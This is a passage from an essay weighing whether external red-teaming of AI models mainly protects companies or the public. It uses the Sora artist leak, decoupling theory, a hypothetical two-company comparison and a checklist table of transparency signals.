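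OpenAI rejected the accusations. A spokesperson quoted in Goldman's *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (2024) said that hundreds of artists had helped the company prioritise features and safeguards, and that taking part was voluntary, "with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool". According to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), the artists only had to use Sora responsibly and keep confidential details private.

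The participants' lack of duties is a decent answer to the charge of exploitation, because they could leave, but a worse answer to the charge of publicity. Someone who doesn't have to use the product or report anything isn't doing much red-teaming, although the company may still benefit from naming them in an announcement. OpenAI had a reason to approve what participants shared, since a realistic video from an unreleased generator could mislead people, but the same rule let it keep Sora's failures from the public.

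The protest is limited evidence. Only about 20 of the hundreds of artists took part, according to OODA Loop, and they were complaining about art, pay and promotion. They had no special knowledge of how OpenAI treated the people who tested Sora for dangerous content. Their experience still suggests that a company can recruit people as "red teamers" and then give them a role closer to promotion.

The label "red-teamed" can mislead even when nobody is promoting anything. *When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater* says that the automated testing tools its author built for the company Giskard made it easy to run a set of hostile prompts, produce "a nice report" and call it red-teaming. A customer who reads that a product "has been red-teamed" can't tell whether it went through this kind of test or several weeks of determined attack.

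### What "mainly" could mean

People who accept all four premises can still disagree about the conclusion, because "mainly" may refer to the company's motive, the exercise's design, its effect, or what would be lost without it.

Companies have selfish reasons to test their models, and some of these also benefit their customers. Gillespie and colleagues argue that the first company to "tame" its models could capture the market, since businesses want chatbots that don't invent things. In 2024, Air Canada was held liable for a false claim by its customer service chatbot. An airline that tests its chatbot only to avoid similar liability will still give passengers better information. A selfish motive matters most when the company's interests conflict with the public's, as they do when the people harmed are neither customers nor likely to sue.

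Critics have a stronger case when they argue that the exercise is designed so that it would help the company even if it made nobody safer. A company that picks the questions, keeps its thresholds private and approves the report can benefit from the exercise even if it ignores every finding.

External red-teaming can end up mainly protecting the company without anyone planning it. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on a theory of organisations called *decoupling*, in which an organisation either adopts a policy and doesn't carry it out, or carries it out faithfully without achieving its purpose. The second is more likely when it is hard to see whether a practice works, because staff can still improve the procedure. This fits red-teaming well, since a test that finds no problems may mean either that the model is safe or that the test was weak. But the theory comes from earlier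 research rather than from the paper's 17 interviews, which were conducted in China, and only two of the interviewees worked for independent red-teaming companies.

If "mainly" refers to effects, testing the claim means comparing what the company gained with what everyone else gained. The public gained something from the documented repairs. Nobody seems to have measured how many sales a company wins, or how much regulation it avoids, by citing its red team. Even with those figures, it isn't obvious how to weigh the company's gains against the public's, so the claim about effects has been neither proven nor disproven.

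The argument is weakest if it means that companies would lose more than the public if external red-teaming ended. A company that stopped inviting outsiders on its own would look careless beside its rivals, but if all companies stopped at once, none would look worse than the others, so they might lose little. The public would lose protection from faults that internal teams miss. Those teams would catch some of the faults that outsiders now find, but probably not all, given how much the UK institute found in safeguards that OpenAI's own staff had built. Even Data & Society (2023), whose policy brief is sceptical of red-teaming as a general solution, concluded that it has a specific role in identifying risks.

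### Quill and Reed

Two hypothetical companies, Quill and Reed, each have a model in which outside testers find 40 faults. Quill fixes all 40 and never tells anyone, while Reed publishes all 40 and fixes none.

| Meaning of "mainly" | Quill | Reed |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | May only be afraid of lawsuits | May sincerely believe in openness |
| Design | Could stop fixing faults without anyone noticing | Anyone can see the neglect |
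| Effect on its own users | They are safer | They are warned, if they read the report |
| Loss if testing stopped | The repairs | The warnings, and lessons for other companies |

Most people would rather use Quill's model, but Reed may do more good overall. Suppose ten other companies read Reed's report, and each finds ten of the faults in its own model and fixes five. That makes 50 repairs, compared with Quill's 40. But criminals can read the report too, and Reed's users are still exposed to every fault it describes.

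Quill's testing, by contrast, does protect its users, but they have no good reason to believe so, because from the outside Quill looks exactly like a company that keeps its results secret and fixes nothing. If Quill started to advertise its red team, a sceptic would reasonably but mistakenly doubt that the testing protects users.

### Signs that outsiders can check

To be believed, a company has to let people see which findings led to which changes. Feffer and colleagues want every report to state at least what resources the exercise used, whether it met goals set in advance, what the company did about the findings, and what other tests the company ran. Weedon asks companies to explain which risks they chose to reduce and why, and whether findings led to changes or "merely documentation".

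The table combines these requests with points from the cases above. No single row is decisive, because a company may have a good reason to withhold the details of a weapon, and a cynical one could publish a long list of trivial fixes. The hardest signs to fake are those that hurt the company, such as reporting a serious fault it hasn't fixed.

| What to check | Suggests protection of the company | Suggests safety work |
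|---|---|---|
| Scope | It lists the subjects tested | It also names serious risks that nobody tested, and explains why |
| Thresholds | It decides what a result means after seeing it | It publishes beforehand which results would require action |
| Effort | It says the model was "extensively red-teamed" | It gives the hours, cost, methods and versions tested |
| Known flaws | It pays for new ones and is silent about old ones | It keeps a public list of known flaws and their status |
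| Findings | It describes only faults it has fixed | It also describes unfixed faults, without dangerous details |
| Response | It says that findings "informed" the launch | It matches each serious finding to a change, or to a reason for making none |
| Repairs | It announces that a fault is fixed | The people who found the fault try again and publish the result |
| Publicity | Testers appear in the announcement but can't criticise the product | Testers can publish their criticisms on the same day |
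| Bad news | The evaluator isn't invited back | The evaluator returns with equal or better access |
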